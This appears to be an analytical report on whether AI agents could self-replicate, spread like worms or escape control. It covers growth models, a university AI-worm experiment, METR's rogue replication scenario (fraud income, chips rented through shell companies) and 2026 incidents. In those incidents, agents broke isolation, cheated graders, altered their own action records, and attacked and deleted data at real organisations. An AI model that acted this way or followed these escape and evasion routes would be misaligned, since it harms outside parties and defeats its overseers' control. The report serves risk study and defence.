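AI agents can spread for days across an undefended test network, with copies making further copies. No published experiment shows whether they would survive once people started removing them. The best-documented AI worm took about five days to reach half of a small, deliberately vulnerable network. That is much slower than some ordinary worms, which have crossed the whole internet in less than a day, so a company monitoring its network would have had a fair chance of stopping the AI worm early.

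### When the number of copies grows

Suppose each copy makes *b* successful copies of itself a day, and a fraction *d* of the copies disappears each day because someone removes them, a machine breaks or the server rent goes unpaid. The population grows only if *b* is larger than *d*. It then doubles every ln 2/(*b* − *d*) days, where ln 2 is about 0.69. The figures in the table are invented, and each row starts with 100 copies.

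| *b* | *d* | What happens | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | Doubles every 3.5 days | About 40,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | Doubles every 14 days | About 450 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Stays level | About 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | Halves every 3.5 days | Probably none |

Defenders can shrink the population without finding every copy, but they have to keep removing copies. At the rates in the last row, 10,000 copies would take about 46 days to fall to one. If the defenders stopped after 30 days, with about 25 copies left, and *d* dropped back to 0.1, the population would reach 10,000 again a month later.

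Removal is easiest at the start, when there are few copies and they may all die out by chance. At the rates in the first row, a single copy and all its descendants have a one-in-three chance (*d*/*b*) of dying out. Starting from ten copies, the chance is about 1 in 59,000.

The formula also assumes that copies never run out of machines. A simple correction is to multiply *b* by the share of suitable machines still free. Growth then stops when copies occupy a share 1 − *d*/*b* of suitable machines, which is two-thirds in the first row. From then on, copies retake machines as fast as defenders clean them, so deleting a copy without repairing the flaw that let it in may achieve little.

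Larger groups may also be better at spreading. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models agents that work together to gain computing power. A successful joint attempt adds *κ* new agents for each existing one, while a fraction *μ* of the agents drops out, so the population grows when the chance of success is above *μ*/*κ*. With invented values of 0.5 for *κ* and 0.1 for *μ*, the threshold is 20%. A group of ten agents that succeeds 10% of the time would then shrink, but a group of a hundred of the same agents would grow if working together raised its success rate to 30%.

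If this is right, a safety test on a handful of agents can't rule out growth in a large group. But the model also assumes that a bigger population is no easier to detect and never runs short of targets, and both assumptions favour growth. Crawley and Tanaka offer the model as a toy theory rather than a prediction.

### A worm that adapts to each machine

In June 2026, Jonas Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto and three other institutions published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. Their worm used an open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, to devise a separate attack for each machine it targeted. The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. Each run started from one machine, with no prior information about the others and no human help.

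On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The paper gives the share of the network exploited as 73.8%, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 flaws gives 73.8%. The paper's figure for copying, 61.8% of the network, is correct.

Only 44% of attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, mostly because the model wrote faulty code. The worm made up for this by having other copies try again. Even so, about 30% of the machines had not been taken over by the end of the week. Some must have been much harder to exploit than others, because if every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, five attempts would be enough to take over a machine about 94% of the time.

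Owners can stop a conventional worm by repairing the flaws it was built to exploit. This one could also read public security notices about new flaws. The researchers added three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training ended, and the worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts against them. No single update would stop a worm like this, although installing every update promptly would leave it far fewer flaws to exploit.

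The researchers made the network easy for the worm to spread through. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Any machine could reach any other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. They also supplied purpose-built tools for installing new copies, so the worm's 88% success rate at that stage is not comparable with the rates in Palisade's experiment, where agents had to work out the installation themselves. However, they gave the worm no means of hiding, which a real attacker would want.

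Only five of the 33 machines counted as having AI chips. Copies on the other 28 could run the worm's harness but had to send requests to a model elsewhere. The researchers were also short of chips, so every copy in the main runs used a shared pool of chips outside the simulated network. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a machine with a chip in 22 of 32 attempts. Most of the 20.4 copies therefore did not have their own weights, and would not count as self-replication under the definition that requires a complete replica.

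Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of failure, because a copy that loses its model can switch to another one. But if only five machines on a network can run a model, defenders have only five to find. If they disconnected all five and blocked access to models outside the network, the remaining copies could no longer plan attacks.

The worm spread roughly linearly at first, at about three machines a day, rather than following the exponential curve in the table. It then slowed as the easy targets ran out. By the time there were 16 copies, each was making only about 0.2 new ones a day. The experiment is good evidence that *b* can be well above zero on an undefended network, but it provides almost no evidence about *d*, which was close to zero throughout because nobody was removing copies.

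### Finding and removing copies

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) describes how fast earlier worms spread. The Morris worm spread across the early internet within hours in 1988, Code Red reached hundreds of thousands of machines in less than a day, and Slammer infected most of the vulnerable machines in about ten minutes. The AI worm was far slower because it needed hundreds of requests to its model for each target. Better chips and smaller models will make it faster, but for now people have days to respond rather than minutes.

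The worm was also easy to recognise because it left consistent traces, such as attempts to use the same stolen passwords on one machine after another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment "stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation", and points out that familiar measures still block the worm's routes. Defenders can isolate infected machines, cancel stolen passwords, install updates and divide the network so that each machine can reach only the few it needs. In the growth model, isolating machines raises *d* and the other three measures lower *b*.

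An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would hide the worm better than this prototype does, perhaps by having it rebuild itself, as JackPoterz's agents did with other malware. But a copy that is harder to find because it sends less traffic and waits longer between attacks also makes fewer copies, so a lower *d* tends to come with a lower *b*. A worm that attacks very rarely might survive for a long time without ever becoming numerous.

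How well removal works also depends on who controls the machine. A company can shut down its own servers, and a cloud provider can close an account. The owner of an infected television box may never notice the infection and has no security staff to call. If someone deliberately runs a copy on their own hardware, companies and cloud providers can't remove it, though the police may be able to.

Even after every running copy was removed, someone could restart the worm, as with any malware, because the weights of open models stay on public websites and the worm's files may survive in a backup. But the restarted worm would have only a few copies at first, and that is when it is easiest to stop.

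### Could cheap devices keep it alive?

Household devices far outnumber servers with AI chips. After running a model across 15 television boxes, Zhou and Freeman warned in October 2026 that copies spreading through such devices would be hard to shut down because they would have no central point. They expected the copies to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days.

Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), held more than two million devices at its peak, many of them cheap television boxes. The researchers calculated, according to 华尔街见闻, that two million devices in groups of fifteen could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with the combined computing power of about 40 H100s, a common data-centre chip. The reported total of 80,000 tokens a second seems too high, since 133,000 copies at 0.39 tokens a second each would produce about 52,000. At roughly $3 an hour per chip, anyone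 could rent the same computing power for about $120 an hour, so a botnet like this would be valuable for its resilience and hardly at all for its speed.

Each copy would also reproduce slowly. If taking over a new device required 300 requests to the model with answers of 500 tokens each, writing those answers at 0.39 tokens a second would take about four and a half days. A complete new copy needs 15 devices, so it would take more than two months if each device required a new attack. If the devices were identical, the copy could reuse its first successful attack, and the total would fall to days. Zhou and Freeman's doubling time is therefore plausible mainly for large numbers of similar devices.

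Splitting a model across devices also makes it fragile. If each box had a 1% chance of being unplugged on a given day, a copy that needed all 15 would lose at least one on 14% of days. It would then need a spare box to take over the missing piece. A smaller model could fit on one device, but it might be too unreliable to be useful. Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter model on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same as one of the television boxes. When given control of three household devices, the model tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

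In Zhou and Freeman's other test, GLM-5.2 set up a smaller model on eight simulated devices. Critics focused on what the test left out. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who had objected that the target machines required no password, also wrote that the experiment "failed to demonstrate the headline". He is right that no small model replicated itself in the test. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the technology journalist Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections, while the business professor Ethan Mollick took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

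The missing password is a weaker objection for these devices than for company servers, because Kimwolf could hardly have grown so large if most cheap boxes were well protected. A more serious limitation, which Zhou and Freeman disclosed, is that the simulated devices were too small to run the model directing the spread, so it ran on a separate server. Switching off that central server would have stopped the system they tested.

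### The end-of-2026 forecast

Zhou and Freeman's forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 simply extends the past trend in their test results. Zhou and Freeman called the date a rough estimate and expected small replicators to become possible some time after that.

As of early December 2026, no published test had shown a small model matching GLM-5.2 on this task, but the forecast still had a few weeks to run. The closest later work is on hacking. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (November 2026) examines whether models running on one consumer graphics card can trigger known software flaws from a description. It notes that in an earlier study, GPT-4 exploited most of a set of recently disclosed flaws while the eight open models exploited none, and that open models have since narrowed the gap. This fits the trend, but triggering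 a known flaw is only a small part of copying a model to another machine.

The forecast may matter less than it seems, because small models had already done more in other experiments. Palisade's chain of four machines used a model with 27 billion parameters, and Guan and colleagues' worm ran on a single chip. Both had far better hardware than a television box, and the worm had a harness that supplied technical information the model lacked. A better harness could get a small model through Zhou and Freeman's test before the models improve enough to pass without one, though hardware would still limit how fast it could spread.

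### Earning money and renting chips

A population of AI agents could also pay for its computing power. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) describes a scenario in which agents that nobody controls earn money, buy or rent chips, run more copies on them and use the copies to earn more. METR looked for an obstacle that would clearly prevent this and found none.

METR considered online crime as a source of income for AI agents. Fraudsters already make billions of dollars a year by impersonating colleagues or suppliers in business emails, and METR estimated that agents with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions. The agents could get computing power by renting chips through shell companies or buying the graphics cards sold to gamers. They could spread over many small, hidden clusters to avoid being shut down. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents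 could multiply and acquire resources* summarises METR's view that the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut these clusters down.

Today's prices allow a rough check on the first two steps. The largest model in Palisade's experiment needs chips that rent for $5 to $8 an hour, so one copy has to earn between $120 and $192 a day to keep running. An income of $100 million a year would pay for about 1,400 to 2,300 copies. There could be more agents than copies, because one running model can serve several agents at once. This would be a large criminal organisation, but it could grow only by finding new victims as well as new chips.

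Chips are also easier to trace than money. A seller of computing power has a customer and a payment to trace, and it can switch off the machine. No model passed a simulated identity check in AISI's 2025 tests, though that result is now old and a human accomplice could pass the check instead. If the chips are gaming cards, someone has to receive the parcels, plug in the cards and pay the electricity bill.

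Agents could avoid the hardware problem by copying themselves without the model weights. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and a free harness, and call a model that someone else runs. Such an agent can copy itself in seconds to almost any computer, but its copies depend on outside suppliers, who can read their requests and close their accounts. Copying this way would raise *b*, but it would also raise *d* unless the agent kept finding stolen accounts to use.

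METR's scenario makes it easy to overlook competition. An escaped open-weight model would start several months behind the best closed models and fall further behind every month. Honest customers could hire a better agent from a known company. Criminals with access to better models would compete for the same victims, and banks and email providers would use newer models to detect the fraud. To keep up, the population of copies could switch to each new open-weight model as it came out. It would keep its harness and bank accounts, but the AI system that survived would not be the one that escaped.

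Defenders also don't need to meet the standard in METR's conclusion about hidden clusters. Finding every cluster may well be impractical, but under the growth condition they only need to find clusters faster than new ones appear. If each cluster took 100 days to earn enough for another (a *b* of 0.01), removing slightly more than 1% of them a day would shrink the population. Copies that rent chips with money from slow fraud would probably be easier to suppress than a worm that steals its machines, because they have to earn the money before they can spread.

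METR gave a specific test for rogue replication lower priority than tests of general autonomy and the ability to adapt. This seems sensible, as most of the skills are the same. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had already broken out of the systems meant to contain them and into other people's systems, but that full escape was still hypothetical.

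### Would a state release one?

An AI worm is more likely to come from people than from a model acting on its own. The consultant Jeff Watkins told Live Science that attackers were a more immediate worry than rogue AI "roaming the internet". Guan and colleagues thought state hackers were probably doing similar research, but gave no evidence. No government is publicly known to have released an AI worm.

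The main precedent is NotPetya, a conventional worm. The American and British governments say Russian military hackers released it against Ukraine in June 2017. It spread to dozens of countries, hitting multinational companies and even businesses in Russia. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* puts the damage at more than $10 billion and notes that a fix for the flaw the worm exploited had been available for months.

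A cautious government could conclude from NotPetya that it can't control where a worm stops, while a reckless one could conclude that the sanctions on Russia and the criminal charges against individual officers cost Russia far less than the damage it caused. NotPetya is therefore weak evidence that fear of losing control would stop every state, especially one already at war or under heavy sanctions.

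States have also built worms with limits. Stuxnet spread to computers in many countries but did little harm to most of them because its destructive part acted only on particular industrial equipment. An AI worm could also have a list of permitted targets or an expiry date, but such limits are less dependable in a program that can change itself. Guan and colleagues' worm rewrote its own code several times after a failed attempt. They concluded that no safeguard on a machine under the worm's control could be relied on to contain it, and put their containment outside its reach. A state that releases a worm into foreign networks has no outside containment, so it would have to rely on safeguards on machines the worm controls.

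Others could also capture and reuse a released worm. NotPetya used an exploit that had leaked from the NSA. Anyone who captured a copy of an AI worm would get its harness, which seems to be the hardest part to build, and could use it against the country that made it.

A self-spreading worm seems to offer only modest benefits to a state that already has skilled hackers. Vapor Panda ran its large campaign with agents that its operators directed from outside and could stop at any time. Stolen chips make a worm nearly free to run, but computing costs are a small part of an intelligence agency's budget. Spies would also lose the secrecy they depend on if their tool kept spreading after reaching its target.

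A worm adds the ability to carry on without its operators. That could be useful inside a single network with no internet connection or, as Air and colleagues suggest, one whose owners are trying to force the intruders out. By 2028, a state seems more likely to use self-copying agents in this confined way than to release them on the open internet. The state could still lose control of them, because a contractor's laptop or a link to a supplier can connect the target to other networks.

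## Would AI systems try to spread or break out unprompted?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Investigators found that the agents were pursuing a test score or an assigned task. Some models have tried to copy themselves in experiments designed to encourage this, but no published case outside such experiments shows an AI system copying its weights to survive.

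### The argument from self-preservation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the classic reason to expect such behaviour in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An AI system that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal will make more progress towards almost any goal if it keeps running. Money, computing power and access to other machines also help with most goals. Omohundro concluded that advanced systems would tend to protect themselves and gather resources without being programmed to, unless their designers counteracted the tendency. Such a system would also have a reason to copy itself, because the copy could keep pursuing the goal if someone deleted the original.

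The strength of this reason depends on the goal. Suppose a system expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it keeps running and 40 if someone switches it off. Lowering the chance of a shutdown by ten percentage points would then gain it six units on average (0.1 × 60), so the system would do it if the effort set its goal back by less than six units. But if the task ends in an hour and nothing afterwards counts, a shutdown next week doesn't affect the goal. So the argument for survival applies fully only to long-term goals, while the argument for resources also applies to short-term ones, since a stolen password can help with a task that ends today.

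The main objection is that trained models may not choose their actions this way. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, so a model could end up with many habits that depend on the situation and no single goal it pursues everywhere. Such a model might work on a program for hours without doing anything to keep itself running the next day. Developers also train models to accept correction.

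On the other hand, developers increasingly reward models for finishing long, difficult tasks, and gaining extra access sometimes helps. A model could therefore learn a habit of seeking resources without ever reasoning the way Omohundro described. Its behaviour would then depend heavily on what its training happened to reward, which only experiments and incidents can show.

### Experiments that tempt models

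Air and colleagues measured only whether models can replicate when told to, but they cite two earlier experiments on whether models would try. In the first, from December 2024, Meinke and colleagues at the testing organisation Apollo Research gave models a goal and let them discover that their operators planned to replace them. Some models, including Claude 3 Opus, sometimes tried to copy dummy files, which appeared to be their own weights, to another server.

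The researchers had given the model nearly everything Omohundro's argument requires: a strongly worded long-term goal, a threat to that goal and an easy way to escape. The result shows that a model given such a goal can act to protect it. It is much weaker evidence that a model would adopt such a goal by itself, and Claude 3 Opus is now very old.

Boxuan Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested agents in more ordinary settings. The agents had access to a cluster, a group of computers managed together, and faced operational pressure such as rising demand on a service. More than half of the models tried to replicate. But starting another copy is a normal way to handle heavy demand, so some of these agents may just have misjudged how many copies they needed. Copying within a cluster that the agent has permission to manage is also very different from escaping.

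AISI reported in late 2025 that it had seen no model attempt to replicate spontaneously. This is consistent with the other two results, because those experiments gave the models a push. All three findings are about models that developers have since replaced.

In one early case, an AI system gathered resources during training without being asked to. According to Live Science, researchers linked to Alibaba reported in a December 2025 paper that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining uses computing power to earn money, so the agent had gained a resource useful for many goals.

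### Three sets of incidents

The July 2026 cases involve much stronger models. All of them happened during hacking tests in which the developer or tester had switched off the usual cyber safeguards. The table covers the cases that investigators have examined most closely.

| Agents | What people told them to attack | Did they know the real target was real? | Did they copy themselves or their weights? |
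|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | A test program, through one specified flaw | Yes, and many noted that it was off limits | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A fictional company | Yes, but it assumed the target was part of the exercise | None reported |
| Anthropic's internal research model | A fictional company | Not at first, and it stopped when it realised | None reported |
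| Claude Mythos 5, in Anthropic's test | A fictional target | It wrote that the target was simulated, despite strong evidence | None reported |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in AISI's test | A hacking challenge | Unclear | None reported |

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 7 July, OpenAI restarted a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to attack a particular program and retrieve a hidden text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages on a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing AI models and data. The attack began in earnest on 11 July.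 Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

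The agents were trying to pass the test, and many of them had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Most of the agents had already worked out the hidden text by cheating. But they had read the paper describing the test and expected a grader to check how they had found the answer too, so they looked for information about the grader.

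METR used an AI model to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited getting information about the scoring system or access to it, 89 cited getting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 cited helping other agents. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, but OpenAI's investigation also found that cheating on the test was a main cause. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found the answer, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting what they had.

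Many agents understood they were going beyond their instructions. One noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. A few agents refused to join. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

The agents showed little sign of trying to keep themselves running. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results could help the others cheat. Agents with plenty of time left recruited agents that had almost none left, and one recruiter asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath". The volunteers may have cared about the group instead of themselves, since most of the others ran on the same model and losing one agent did the group little harm. But in many cases the volunteers believed they had already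 failed their own tasks, which by Omohundro's argument would leave them little reason to keep running.

OpenAI's account of the training supports the idea of a learned habit. Over one of the training runs that led to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and shared data with one another without permission, and some of this earned them a reward. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score.

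In a test OpenAI built after the incident, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but anyone who has a model's weights can run it without those instructions.

Code and stolen keys persisted from one group of agents to the next without any agent copying a model. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found the code and keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Agents then reached a research cluster at OpenAI.

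### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July Anthropic announced three incidents dating back to April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, but these figures don't give a useful rate because the model had no chance to reach a real system in many of the 481 million.

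In each case, Anthropic had asked a model to attack a fictional target and told it there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack, so its limits were less explicit than those of the agents at OpenAI.

Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, but its main failure was assuming, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. It then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic reran parts of the attack with added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model was much less likely to proceed.

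The internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's systems. It had tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica of it. It stopped when it discovered the mistake, but that may have been luck, because the model continued in most of Anthropic's reruns.

Anthropic is most worried by Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public library. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used passwords from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic accepted this explanation in July but later changed its position, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from the model's own statements.

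Several experiments led to the change of mind. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but still mostly attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

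Mythos 5 also looked for money. It needed an email account to publish the package and a phone number to register the account, so it searched for cryptocurrency and tried to use other people's payment credentials. When that failed, it found a free email service. Omohundro predicted this sort of resource-seeking, but here it was on a small scale and for one short task. The early version of Opus 4.6, by contrast, broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon its task and found no way to, which is hard to explain as an attempt to stay running.

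Anthropic then tested newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. The lower rate is evidence of improvement, but we can't tell how often these models would attack a real system.

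### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI's case is different because the internet connection was deliberate. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. Between 25 and 28 July, some models attacked real people while trying to solve a hacking challenge. AISI's security team discovered the attacks on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data leaving its research systems.

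AISI ran 122 attempts with several models. In ten of them (about 8%), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. The share of attempts with such actions was probably much higher for Mythos 5 alone. The Record describes an agent that invented online personas, sent phishing emails to real developers and submitted malicious code to a real software project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the developer rejected the code and that AISI found no resulting harm.

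When AISI disclosed the incident, it was not yet sure at what point the agent had recognised that its actions were real, or how far the agent had mistaken them for part of a fictional test.

A mistaken belief may not be the whole explanation. In Anthropic's reruns of its own incident, Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking even after researchers made it clearer that the systems were real. But the reruns used a different task, so they can't show what the model believed in AISI's test.

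### Finishing a task or trying to survive

On the available evidence, the July agents look much more like agents trying only to finish a task than agents trying to survive. An agent trying to survive would secure somewhere else to run and try to keep people from finding out, while one trying only to finish a task would have no reason to keep stolen access afterwards. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. OpenAI's agents tried hard to deceive the automated grader, and some altered the records of their own actions, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to evade people.

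METR's evidence covered only the period up to 13 July, so it left out the later break-in at OpenAI. METR also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Because there was far too much material for people to read, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was misleading.

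OpenAI's agents ignored explicit limits and kept attacking an outside company, Hugging Face, for days. It made little difference to the company whether they were trying to survive or to pass a test. Live Science argued that the model had not gone rogue, which is fair if "rogue" means pursuing a purpose of its own.

The distinction matters more for predicting self-replication, but even there it is only partly reassuring, because an agent could copy itself for the sake of a task, for example if its time was running out and another computer would let it continue. The agents at Hugging Face had already started to collect generally useful resources. METR counted 66 of the 100 agents it sampled as interested in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were seeking whatever might help the group.

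Most of these agents also had no easy way to copy their weights, because developers normally keep the weights on separate servers from the isolated computers where agents run their commands. The fact that no agent is known to have copied itself is therefore weaker evidence about propensity than it would be if the weights had been easy to reach. An agent running on an open-weight model, however, could download another copy, as some of Palisade's agents did after researchers told them to replicate.

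In July, AI agents broke into outside systems without anyone telling them to. Before then, a person could reasonably have doubted the rogue replication scenario on the grounds that no agent would do this. The scenario also requires an agent to set up a working copy of itself without instructions, pay for or steal the hardware to run it, and continue after its original task has ended. The July agents did none of these, and ending the tests and cutting off their access was enough to stop them.

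Such behaviour could be rare and still matter, because developers run so many agents. If one run in 100,000 led to an attempt at copying, a developer that launched 20,000 agents in each test would expect one attempt every five tests. This rate is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real one. A trial of a few hundred runs would be very unlikely to detect behaviour that rare, and Anthropic's testing before release had not led it to expect behaviour as severe as Mythos 5's.

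## How near do developers, governments and forecasters judge these risks?

Forecasters in 2025 expected AI to help hackers a great deal by 2027. It has done so already, with less human direction so far than the British government predicted. Public evidence has not confirmed a forecast that AI would soon give terrorists substantial help with biological weapons. The main forecasts about self-replication and stolen models are for early 2027. For later years, experts disagree mostly about whether AI will soon speed up its own development, and how much that would matter outside the laboratory.

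### Britain's forecast to 2027

The NCSC's May 2025 assessment used the British government's standard scale of likelihood, in which "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35%, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50%, "highly likely" 80 to 90% and "almost certain" at least 95%. Its forecasts run "to 2027", which could mean the start or the end of that year.

| Prediction | Likelihood given | Result by December 2026 | Main evidence |
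|---|---|---|---|
| AI's most significant effect is in finding and exploiting flaws | Highly likely | Met | Mythos Preview exploited zero-days in every major operating system and browser |
| Attackers exploit published flaws sooner | Almost certain | Met | exploit_agent turned software fixes into attacks without human approval |
| A wider range of groups gets AI hacking tools | Highly likely | Met | Chinese, North Korean and criminal groups all used ARTEX |
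| Attacks grow through familiar techniques, not new ones | Highly likely | Met | Government warnings in late 2026 described familiar attacks at greater speed |
| Only highly capable states use AI to its full potential in advanced operations | None given ("near-term") | Not met | Criminals and a lone hacktivist ran operations that once needed a skilled team |
| Nobody develops fully automated, advanced attacks | Such attacks "unlikely" | Not met | Agents attacked Hugging Face with nobody directing them |
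| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers | Realistic possibility | Not yet due | No public measure exists |

Whether the NCSC was right about automated attacks depends on what counts as "advanced", which it did not define. The exploit_agent system attacked whatever had not been updated, so one could call its attacks opportunistic. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to dismiss because hundreds of agents cooperated against a single company, although the NCSC had expected that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop". However, the agents had a huge computing budget and little reason to avoid detection, and no government is publicly known to have run anything similar.

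Something with a 30% chance of happening will happen nearly a third of the time, so this miss does not show that the forecast was careless. But the other miss was in the same direction. The NCSC expected most groups outside the leading states to repurpose commercial and open models, and they did. Those models turned out to be good enough for work that the agency thought would still require scarce expertise. (Secret state operations may be better than anything on the public record, in which case the NCSC could still be right about who uses AI best.)

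The last row would be hard to score even with good data, because a forecast of 40 to 50% fits almost equally well whether or not the event happens.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The scenario's dates refer to OpenBrain's best model, released or not, so tests of released models may lag behind what it describes.

| Event in the scenario | Date | Result by December 2026 | Main evidence |
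|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model is a good hacker | Late 2025 | Met | Claude did much of the work in a Chinese espionage campaign |
| It could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons | Late 2025 | Not met, on public evidence | Mid-2025 models gave novices no measurable advantage on core laboratory tasks |
| A newer model could survive and replicate if it escaped | January 2027 | Not yet due | Open-weight models have copied themselves, but only in laboratories |
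| China steals that model's weights | February 2027 | Not yet due | No public report of such a theft |

The biology forecast depended on models having expert knowledge of every field and being able to browse the web. They had both abilities by late 2025. Nobody has shown that these abilities provide substantial help, though the laboratory trial was too small to rule it out. If a trial of 2026 models found a clear benefit, the scenario's forecast of the danger would have been correct but too early.

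For replication, the scenario describes a model that can plan and carry out break-ins at AI servers, install copies of itself, evade detection, and use the servers as a base for pursuing any other goals. Palisade's agents broke into easy targets and installed copies, but there is hardly any evidence on whether models can evade detection. The scenario itself calls it doubtful how well the model would do as the weeks went by. A company might find in January that its best unreleased model fits this description and not publish the result, so the forecast could come true without outsiders being able to tell.

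The theft depends much less on AI. Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years, and they use an employee's credentials to steal the weights in under two hours. OpenBrain's security is then at level 3 on RAND's scale, too weak to stop a determined state. Two of the conditions that lead up to the theft have already appeared in reality. In the scenario, China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026, and AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models that July. OpenBrain withholds its dangerous new model from the public in January 2027, and Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026.

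*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two people who helped write the scenario, found that quantitative measures such as benchmark scores and company valuations had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%. The scenario predicted a model that could survive and replicate by January 2027, 21 months after it was published. At 75% of the predicted pace, that model would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027. At 65%, it would arrive in December 2027. These dates are rough, since self-replication may not advance at the same rate as benchmark scores or valuations.

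### Official assessments in 2026

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, is the broadest official assessment of all three claims. It concluded that AI was automating more of the work in cyberattacks but could not yet carry out a whole attack alone, and it reported no known fully autonomous attack in the real world. The events of July and Google's November findings have made that conclusion out of date. On biology, the report left open whether models give novices meaningful help, and nothing published since has settled the question.

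The experts treated self-replication as part of a larger problem, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. They judged that current systems lacked the abilities this would require but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Palisade's experiment and the Toronto worm, which came out a few months later, are consistent with that improvement. They don't show that current systems have all the necessary abilities, because the copies faced no defenders.

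Later official documents, such as the FBI's December warning about automated cyberattacks, mostly address one risk at a time. METR's president testified on 30 September at a US Senate subcommittee hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he urged policymakers to rely on what people have observed AI systems doing.

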